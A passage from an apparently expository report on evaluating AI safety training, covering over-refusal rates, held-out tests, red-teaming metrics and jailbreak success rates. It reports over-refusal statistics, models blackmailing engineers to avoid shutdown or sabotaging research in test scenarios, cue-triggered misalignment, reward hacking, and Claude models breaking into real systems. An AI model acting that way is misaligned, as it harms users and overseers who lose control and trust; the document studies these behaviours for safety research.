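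Improvement on several benchmarks at once may therefore reflect a single change, such as a greater tendency to refuse. The researchers also found that about ten well-chosen questions could reproduce a model's score on several of the individual benchmarks. That saves money when ranking models, but the ten questions can't reveal a kind of failure that the full benchmark doesn't test for.

### Measuring over-refusal

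A model that refuses more of everything will do better on nearly any set of harmful prompts, including new and hidden ones. MLCommons acknowledges that a useless model could pass AILuminate, which does not measure usefulness, though it considers such a model unlikely. To detect excessive refusal, a developer needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

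XSTest includes prompts of this kind, and Microsoft published results for its Phi-3 models and several competitors:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Phi-3-small refused 30 more unsafe prompts than Llama 3, but also 60 more safe ones. Phi-3-medium did worse than Llama 3 at both refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones, so the two goals don't always conflict, and better training can improve one without worsening the other. The table doesn't show how much of Phi-3-small's over-refusal came from safety fine-tuning, but the refusal training in *Safety for Whom?* gives more direct evidence that such training can cause over-refusal.

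XSTest is small and public. Llama 3's 2.4% is six of the 250 safe prompts, and the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be from 1% to 5%. A developer should also write harmless prompts on the topics of each training round. If the new training data is about forged prescriptions, the test should include questions from pharmacists about how to recognise one. AutoRed's fine-tuning experiment needed such a test because its training prompts resembled professional questions. Its main check on usefulness was MT-Bench, a general test of answer quality, where the score fell only from 7.2 to 7.0. A model could get that score and still refuse many legitimate questions from engineers and pharmacists.

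Artificial Analysis now pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Its index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight because the harms it covers are severe.

The weight given to each rate can determine which model scores higher. On XSTest, a simple average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of safe prompts answered gives Llama 3 about 90% and Phi-3-small 85%. If refusals of unsafe prompts count twice as much as answers to safe ones, Phi-3-small scores 89% and Llama 3 scores 87%. The same could happen with two versions of one model, so developers should publish both rates alongside any combined score.

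## Experiments that train on one kind of prompt and test on another

New test prompts can reveal that an improvement is narrow, but they rarely show why. To find the cause, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they fine-tune identical copies of a model on different data and give every copy the same test. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in training data caused the gap.

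The researchers also know how much each training set differs from the test and can increase that difference in steps. AutoRed's fine-tuning experiment varied the source of the prompts. Other experiments have varied the category of harm, or trained a model on chat and tested it on agent tasks.

### Leaving out a category of harm

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of the resulting model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned copies of this model, each on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. For some copies, the safety examples covered all the usual categories of harm. For others, they covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

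A request can belong to two categories, so the researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons and examples of illegal acts that also involved misinformation. They could then test each narrowly trained copy on a category it had not seen.

Every narrow copy was much safer than the starting model, even on the category missing from its training. The worst of them still gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often. But none was as safe as the matching copy trained on the same number of examples from a broader set of harms. Training on one kind of harm therefore carried over to others, and covering more kinds still helped.

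The experiment also shows why a developer shouldn't choose a training method by its in-distribution score alone. The researchers wrote the safe responses according to four different sets of ethical principles. The set based on virtue ethics produced the safest model after broad training, but the set based on consequentialism did significantly better than the other three when the training examples covered only harassment.

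These results are encouraging, but the starting model complied with nearly everything, so it had a lot of room to improve. A commercial model in its sixth round of safety fine-tuning may start from a harmful response rate of a few per cent, and its remaining failures are probably harder to fix. Part of the gain may also come from a general tendency to refuse, although the training had a more specific effect that carried over too, as models trained on consequentialist responses became more likely to endorse utilitarian statements.

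### Training on test-like scenarios and on advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a larger difference between training and test prompts, from chat to agent tasks. Anthropic had earlier published fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could protect itself or its goals by doing something unethical. In these scenarios, models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been chat without tools.

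The researchers fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They then measured how often each copy took the unethical option, averaged over three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic published the scenarios after Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), so the model could not have memorised them during that stage.

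| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with better-reasoned responses | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same better-reasoned data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

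The second row is surprising because training removed only a third of the misaligned actions, even though each of the roughly 10,000 training transcripts showed an AI declining almost the same temptation as in the test.

To get better-reasoned responses, the researchers added instructions to the prompt while the model wrote, then deleted them before training. One version told the model to act openly, respect established rules, and leave final decisions to people. The model declined the temptation both with and without the instructions, but with them it was more likely to discuss its obligations. In one transcript written with the instructions, it notes that altering performance data would be falsification, then plans to object to an unfair measure through proper channels. In one written without them, an AI that assesses damaged boats dwells on a rival system's faults before briefly refusing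 to sabotage it. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so dataset size doesn't explain the gap between datasets.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs but says that operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators should set the limit. Training on three million tokens of such conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of data that resembled the test.

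The quality of the responses in the advice data mattered far more than the format of the conversation, so the data's difference from the test does not by itself explain why it worked. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely below the original 22%. When they instead skipped the step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method.

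### Why training near the test weakens the test

In a separate assessment, an older version of Anthropic's automated search for many kinds of misaligned behaviour, the advice-trained model also did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios close to the test can lower a model's score on that test without making the model much safer elsewhere, and can make the remaining problems harder for the developer to detect.

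A test of three scenarios is useful because its results indicate how a model may behave in many other situations. A model that blackmails people in the test may also misuse power in situations nobody has written down. If the developer trains the model on near-copies of the test, the results no longer show how it behaves elsewhere. A fall from 22% to 1% on the test could then accompany a large improvement in other situations, a small one, or none.

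Something like this may have happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with copies of Sonnet 4.

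The warning applies less to narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train against these directly, because the developer wants to fix the problem itself and isn't using it as a sign of anything else. A developer running repeated rounds can fix such problems directly and keep a separate set of scenarios for measuring general progress.

The researchers used the three scenarios in *Teaching Claude Why* to compare many versions of the training data, so the scenarios were not strictly held-out prompts. The advice data wasn't blind to the test either, because the process for writing it began with a summary of the behaviour Anthropic wanted to prevent, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Choosing the best of several datasets can't plausibly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it could exaggerate smaller differences.

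Anthropic also designed the scenarios, the training data and the separate assessment, and judged its own models. Its assessments have since missed serious problems. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this severe in its tests before release, none of which had combined mixed signals about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

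### Safety that depends on the context

A model can also learn to behave well in most contexts while still misbehaving in one. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created this problem on purpose in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programming tasks in which the assistant writes insecure code without saying so. Earlier research had found that such training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, such as by giving dangerous medical advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

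The researchers then tried to repair the models with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. They tested each model on eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They ran the test once without any cue and once with a cue from the code training, an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

After training on 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the cue, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. An unmodified GPT-4o gave none. Across eight questions and three training runs, 0.41% is about 10 answers in 2,400, and most of those came from two questions. The difference is probably real, but the ratio is very uncertain.

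The later benign training seems to have removed nearly all of the cued misbehaviour as well, though not quite as thoroughly as the ordinary kind. In a separate experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code and benign conversations in a single training set. When 90% of that set was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time when the cue was present, compared with 0.41% after the later benign training.

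The results of the mixing experiment are more worrying. When only 20% of the training data was insecure code, the cue raised the rate of misaligned answers to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. One possible reason for the contrast with the repair experiment is that a mixed training set rewards a model until the end of training for telling the two contexts apart, writing insecure code in one and behaving well in the other.

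The cue can be a subject instead of a format. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues call their setup a toy. They used small fine-tuning runs and deliberately harmful data, and they knew which cues to try because they had chosen the data. The benign examples were ordinary requests for help, so they may have been less effective than safety fine-tuning aimed at the failures. A commercial developer is more likely to have a few bad examples scattered through a large collection, and it might never guess the cue. Rewording the test prompts would help only if one of the new versions contained the cue.

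MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published more realistic evidence in November 2025, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. The models in that research had learned to cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agent tests. A developer using only the chat-like tests would have missed this remaining misalignment.

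In one version of the research sabotage scenario, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was named something other than Claude. They suspect that some of the model's safety training had become tied to the character called Claude.

### Why safe behaviour may transfer poorly between tasks

Agent tasks raise a different difficulty because acting safely often depends on the details of the task. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space doesn't need to refuse, but it does need to work out which files matter.

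Plaut tested 19 open models on 144 simulated tasks of this kind, and all of them scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut then trained four of these models, which had already received safety training from their developers. He trained each one on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, repeating this with three random splits. Safety improved on the unseen tasks, so training on this kind of task succeeded where the developers' earlier training had not.

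Across all the training methods, models that became safer also became less helpful, and training for both goals at once did no better. This happened even though the training data contained safe and helpful examples, in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options. Part of the gain that carried over may therefore have been general caution, an agent's equivalent of over-refusal.

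Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the failure is partly due to how safety depends on the task. A small change to a task may require a large change in how to do it safely, even if it barely changes how to do it when safety is ignored. For example, a delivery drone that ignores restricted areas can fly straight to any address, but one that has to avoid them may need a completely different route if the address moves by a few metres. Learning safe routes to some addresses is then less helpful for finding a safe route to a new one.

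They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which a controller steers a system towards a goal while limiting the cost of its actions. The safe controller also has to cope with the worst disturbances that could occur. Let L be the greatest amount by which the best controller can change for each unit of change in the task. Under certain conditions,

L(safe) ≥ c × L(unsafe), where c = α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

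Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the system's current state carries over to the next moment, ‖B‖ measures how strongly the controller's actions affect it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ is larger when actions are penalized less. The factor α, between 0 and 1, depends on how closely the extreme values of these quantities line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, then c is 1/(6‖A‖). When ‖A‖ is 0.1, the safe controller is at least 1.67 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. When ‖A‖ is 0.2, c is below 1, so the formula no longer guarantees that the safe controller is more sensitive. In simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, including in cases the proof doesn't cover.

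The researchers also trained a small language model, with one billion parameters, to copy GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks. GPT-5.2 had safety rules to follow in one condition, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and none in the other. The figures below measure how far the small model's actions were from GPT-5.2's, so lower is better.

| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
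|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.2 without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The small model copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new ones, its error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by only 7% with the other. This error measures how closely the model copies its teacher, not how often it acts harmfully. An agent that copies a safe teacher badly may still do less harm than an accurate copy of a careless one. The experiment also tested only imitation learning, and a larger model might learn the rules behind the examples more easily.

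### Which training data carried over

Chat-only training failed to fix agent behaviour in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, but it worked in *Teaching Claude Why*, which used advice data, and in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). In the latter, Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained two open models on documents that discuss a set of principles and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that follow those principles. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

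In a toy experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on identical conversations about which cheeses an assistant prefers. One copy had earlier been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. The same fine-tuning data can therefore generalise differently depending on how earlier training taught the model to interpret it.

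The training may have failed in some experiments and worked in others because it had different problems to fix. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had learned to cheat, and their bad behaviour persisted in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's misconduct came mainly from a gap in its safety training, since later training on other tasks did not make the behaviour worse. Chat examples may be enough to fill a gap but not to undo a habit learned elsewhere. Training both kinds of model on the same chat data would test this.

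How well a lesson transfers probably also depends on its content. The principle that an AI shouldn't harm people to protect itself or its goals covers every blackmail scenario, but protecting important files and spotting an invalid email address take different precautions. If Slutzky and colleagues are right, broad prohibitions should transfer more easily than such specific precautions, and success on blackmail tests is weak evidence that an agent will handle medical records carefully.

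Explaining the reasons for good behaviour helped in several experiments. Li and colleagues compared three versions of the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with explanations, and the rules expanded with more detailed rules to the same total length. Both additions reduced misaligned actions, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model twists its safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of this failure was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. The benefit may come partly from giving the model more information about what its developer wants, whether as reasons or as rules. With enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B also came close to zero without the documents.

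*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) similarly reports that training a model to take on a safe role lowered attack success rates on unfamiliar tests more than standard fine-tuning did.

Training a model on documents about good behaviour doesn't always make it behave better. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training three copies of a model similar in size to its o4-mini. The first copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in difficult situations, the second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. All three then had further training in reasoning, but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst, as expected. In more realistic chat tests, those two mostly scored about the same, though on one the copy trained on bad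 choices did better than the copy trained on good ones. On agent tests, there was no significant difference among the three.

The lack of safety training is one plausible reason this result differs from Li and colleagues', since their documents worked far better when followed by conversations demonstrating the principles. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, followed only by a small set of general chat examples. The documents also differed. OpenAI's described AIs making particular choices, while many of Anthropic's discussed the principles at length. The models, later training and tests were different too, so we can't isolate the cause from these studies.

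Variety in the training data also seems to help, even when it looks irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary harmful chat requests, without changing the requests themselves. The tools were never useful for answering them. Training on a mixture that included these altered prompts improved behaviour in the agent scenarios faster than training on the originals alone. The effect was small, but it suggests that a developer can extend its safety data to new settings without writing new requests. In its later report on the security incidents, Anthropic also found that adding more safety-related training tasks made its models less likely to explain away evidence that their actions could do real harm, as measured by a test they had not trained on.

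### Models that refuse equally well but differ underneath

All of these experiments judge a model by its responses, but two models with the same responses can differ in how easily their safe behaviour breaks down. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* by modifying three small open models so that they still refused harmful requests but were easier to push into complying. The modified models complied with 0% to 5% of direct harmful requests, and the originals with 0% to 13%. Over-refusal barely changed, and a classifier given the models' internal activity could not tell the two versions apart.

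Further training on harmful examples did reveal a difference between the modified models and the originals. The modified models were complying with at least 80% of harmful requests by the first check, after five training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 steps on average to reach that level. Small, targeted changes to the models' internal state revealed a similar difference. With these changes, the modified models gave harmful responses to 54% to 86% of prompts, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals.

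Jiang and colleagues built these models to prove that such a gap is possible, and they don't claim that ordinary safety fine-tuning produces it. They examined four released models with safety training and found no large gap, although one, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a smaller weakness. A gap would matter most to developers who publish a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it. They can check for one by giving the old and new versions the same further training and comparing how quickly their harmful response rates rise.

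The difference can matter even if nobody changes the model. It did not show up consistently with a fixed set of jailbreaks: the modified Llama model was easier to break than the original, but the modified Gemma model was harder to break. The researchers then attacked both Llama versions with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the algorithm from MART's side experiment, running a new search against each one. The attack succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful requests against the modified version and 16% against the original.

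## Red-teaming each new version afresh

After training a new version of a model, a developer can replay attacks that worked on earlier versions to check whether known failures stay fixed, or search for new attacks to see how hard it is to find other failures.

Meta both retested old attack prompts and searched for new ones when it developed Llama 2, a family of chat models. More than 350 people, including specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity and election fraud, red-teamed successive versions over several months. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, on average, 90% of the prompts that had drawn harmful responses in one exercise no longer did so with the next version. In the new searches, the number of successful attack prompts written per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds on the 7-billion-parameter model.

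The 90% figure is weak evidence of general improvement. Meta used data from the exercises for fine-tuning, so the model had probably trained on some of the replayed prompts. The replay also contained only earlier failures, some of which would not have recurred even without training. To account for this, a developer should also replay the prompts several times on the old version. If the old version fails on 60% of those attempts and the new one on 10%, the failure rate fell from 60% to 10%, not from 100% to 10%.

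A replay is still worth running after every round, because it takes little effort and later training can undo an earlier fix. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using red-team findings to improve both the safety training data and the benchmarks. This works best if each finding goes to only one of them.

Red-teaming each new version afresh also shows how the model fails. Early versions of Llama 2 tended to give harmful answers without comment. Slightly later ones called the content inappropriate but supplied it anyway, and Meta says the latest versions no longer did this. A count of successful prompts would not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

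### Measuring the effort an attack takes

In a new search, each attack has a goal, such as getting instructions for a particular weapon. A common measure is the share of goals testers achieve within a fixed budget of attempts, hours or money. This is easy to understand but can hide large differences between versions. If testers have two hours per goal and achieve every goal on both versions, both score 100%, even if each goal took ten minutes on the old version and ninety on the new one.

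The time or number of attempts before the first failure measures that difference. For Llama 2, 1.8 successful prompts per hour is one every 33 minutes, and 0.45 per hour is one every two hours and 13 minutes.

When some testers run out of time, averaging only the successful searches can understate how much harder the new version is to break. Suppose ten testers get up to two hours with each version and stop when they find a failure. On the old version, all ten succeed, after 40 minutes on average. On the new version, four succeed, after an hour on average, and six find nothing. The average successful search therefore takes 50% longer than before. But dividing the total time spent, 16 hours, by the four failures found gives four hours per failure, six times as long as before. The second calculation is the right one if a tester's chance of success stays about the same from minute to minute.

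These figures are imprecise when testers find few failures. Meta reports its fourfold improvement without a margin of error. If testers had spent 20 hours on each version, they would have found 36 failures in the earlier one and 9 in the later one, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from roughly twofold to eightfold. The interval would be wider if a few skilled testers found most of the failures.

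Testers also repeat tricks that work, so the number of kinds of failure matters as well as the total. Suppose one trick causes 40 of the old version's 50 failures and ten other tricks cause one each. Training that blocks only the first trick removes 80% of the failures but leaves ten of the eleven weaknesses. A developer can catch this by reporting how many kinds of failure testers found within the budget.

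None of these measures shows what an attacker gains after the first success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting, for each tester, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent. Suppose two versions each resist a tester's attacks for five hours. The attack that finally works on the first version also gets answers to 49 other requests within the next hour, while each further request on the second takes another five hours. The first version is far more dangerous, even though the time to first failure is the same.

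Clymer and colleagues count a partly useful answer as a partial success, and their testers lose time whenever the real service would have banned their account. They also want the testers to be more skilled on average than the novices the developer is worried about, and to have similar resources and good incentives. Otherwise, a long search may only show that the testers were weak or didn't try hard.

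For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four released models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable attack, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyber attacks. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

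With a scale like this, a developer can see whether a model improved and whether the improvement is large enough to matter. If a round of safety fine-tuning doubled the cost of attacking Grok 4.5 to $116, the increase would deter almost nobody.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates can differ even if the model is exactly the same. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response for 80 of 100 goals, and has a 10% chance of giving one on each attempt at the other 20. A tester could report any of these rates for it:

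| How the tester measures the rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ten attempts per goal, counting the goals achieved | 13% |
| Different unit: the same attempts, counting the attempts that succeed | 2% |
| Different budget: 50 attempts per goal | 20% |
| Different goals: leaving out 50 of the 80 that never succeed | 26% |
| Different judge: one that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses | 21% |

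Each row after the first changes one thing. A developer who measured the old version by the first method and the new version by the second would report a fall from 13% to 2% even if the model had not changed.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which depends on the goals, the standard of success and the conditions of the attack, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. They found a published comparison that fails the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 responses per goal in which to succeed and the second had one.

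Sending the same request repeatedly can work about as well as using specialised attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its responses unusually random, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study tried 17 attack methods on the same requests, with about as many attempts, and the best method reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that the best attack worked better than repetition.

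Those 160 requests also show how the choice of goals can distort a success rate. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, a request that breaks no reasonable policy. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests in that category clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

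The ranking of two attacks reversed when Nguyen and colleagues gave both the same limit on responses per goal. On Vicuna, an older open model, an attack that keeps rephrasing the request beat one based on fictional stories by 32 percentage points when the rephrasing attack could draw up to 25 responses and the other drew one. When each could draw up to five, the rephrasing attack lost by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rephrasing attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

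The choice of judge mattered at least as much in their tests. A check for standard refusal phrases counted 96% of the attacks that translated requests into less common languages as successful, while a language model counted 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

### A safer model or a weaker attacker

If the attacker changes between rounds, a falling success rate is ambiguous even when the goals, judge, budget and unit stay the same. In MART, the attacker and the target changed together, so the fall in successful attacks in later rounds could mean that the target had become safer or that the attacker had stopped finding new attacks.

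MART's attacker could plausibly have become weaker over time, because each round's attacks were variations on the previous round's successes. Topics on which it stopped succeeding would have dropped out, so its search could have narrowed while weaknesses elsewhere remained. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the attacks no longer produced enough training data. They suggest that further gains would need other attack methods or human testers, which is consistent with this attacker having few weaknesses left that it could find.

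A developer can check whether a drop in the attack success rate reflects a safer model by running the latest attacker on the old version as well. Suppose the rate has fallen from 30% in the first round to 10% in the last. If the latest attacker still succeeds 30% of the time against the old version, the model has probably improved. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the attacker may simply be weaker.

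This check is imperfect because an attacker trained against the new version may miss weaknesses that only the old one had. A fairer comparison starts the same search from scratch against each version, with the same budget, and lets it adapt to each. The developer should also add an attacker that was not used in training, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

Human testers require more precautions than automated attacks. They gain skill, get bored and learn new attacks, so even the same team's results from March and June aren't comparable. Meta's testers attacked the versions of Llama 2 one after another. Later versions would have looked less safe if the testers had improved with practice, and safer if they had run out of ideas, so the fourfold improvement could understate or overstate the real change.

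The developer can solve this by having the same group test both versions over the same period, assigning versions at random without telling anyone which is which. Testers may still recognise a version by its style, so the developer can ask them at the end to guess which version they tested, and treat the result with more caution if they guess right much more often than chance.

### An experiment with random assignment

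Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took several of these precautions in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a classifier to block any new sentence in a story that introduced an injury to a character, and counted any injury it let through as a failure.

Over three rounds, the researchers collected failures from people working by hand, from a language model that paraphrased those failures, and from people using a tool that suggested edits. They added each batch to the training data and removed the same number of ordinary examples, so every version trained on 166,210 examples. The amount of data therefore can't explain any difference between versions.

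For the main comparison, the researchers gave each contractor a randomly chosen version every day without saying which one it was. They also ran a smaller experiment in which contractors worked without the tool. The table shows the average time to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
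| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The final version took about twice as long to defeat with either kind of attack, and chance can't explain the difference. But the training data included examples from both kinds, so the experiment had no independent attacker.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each version on the failures found in the others. The final version resisted attacks written for its predecessors. Attacks written for the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were old ones that the training had missed. Any developer that saves its attacks can run the same test to help distinguish an incomplete fix from one that has caused new problems.

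The same team later found a severe failure, although a blind rating of ten failures per version had suggested that the remaining failures were milder. One researcher spent about 40 minutes writing a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the training data contained few blatant ones. The team came to suspect that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise its attackers' style, and said that its first public account had been too positive.

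### Attackers that adapt to the defence

More recent evidence shows a much larger gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes research in which attackers adapted to the design of each defence. They got past a broad set of recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the reported success rates of fixed attacks against the same defences were near zero. Adaptive attackers usually get many more attempts per goal, which may account for some of the gap. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under attack.

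A low rate of harmful responses to direct requests is still useful, because many people who ask for something harmful will not try anything more elaborate. But it gives almost no information about how well the model resists a determined attacker, and replaying last year's attacks gives almost none either.

The effort needed to attack a model successfully can also fall suddenly after release, because once someone publishes a working attack, others can copy it in minutes. Measures such as time to the first failure describe only how hard an attack is to discover. FAR.AI found that some components of its successful attacks were already in public forums and code repositories. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that red-teaming continue after release, with testers following social media and black markets as real attackers would. In their scheme, the developer keeps updating its risk estimate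 and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate passes a set limit.

### Why red-teaming can't show how common failures are

A single harmful response proves that a model can produce one, so this use of red-teaming, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", doesn't require measuring a success rate. The response disproves any claim that the model never fails in that way and gives the developer something to fix.

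Red-teaming doesn't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts they expect to work, whether or not users often write anything similar. Suppose a trick works half the time. If one conversation in 1,000 includes it, one in 2,000 gets a harmful response. If one in a million includes it, only one in two million does, but the red team's results would be the same.

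The injury classifier shows that results on attacks and on ordinary text can differ widely. Contractors with the tool could defeat the final version in under half an hour. Yet when Ziegler and colleagues tested it on 100,033 passages not written as attacks, it missed only 2 of the 2,447 that contained injuries, partly because it was so strict that it also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages. The original classifier also missed 2. The training had doubled the effort needed for an attack but had not visibly reduced ordinary failures, although with so few misses the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

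A search that finds no failures is equally hard to convert into a failure rate. If a team finds nothing in 300 hours, the rule of three suggests that the same team, working in the same way, would find at most about one failure per 100 hours, but another team might know an attack that works in five minutes. FAR.AI says its failure to break the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety", because it tested only a selection of attacks and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many reusable attacks.

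## Evidence from real use, and whether models behave differently in tests

To find out how often a model gives harmful responses in real use, a developer has to examine its conversations with users. This is hard mainly because harmful responses are rare, so most of the work goes into finding them among many harmless ones.

### Estimating a rare rate

The simplest method is to draw responses at random from the service's records and have people label them. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reliably detecting that the rate had halved would take about 470,000 labelled responses from each version of the model. Few review teams could manage that, so a developer can screen the records with a classifier first and have people check what it flags.

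Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and the developer runs it on a million responses from each version.

| Per million responses | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Harmless responses flagged | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flagged responses that are harmful | 0.9% | 0.4% |

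The classifier flags about 1% of responses, a hundred times the true rate of harmful ones. The new version of the model produces half as many harmful responses, but the number of flags falls by only about 45, and chance alone would typically change it by about 140.

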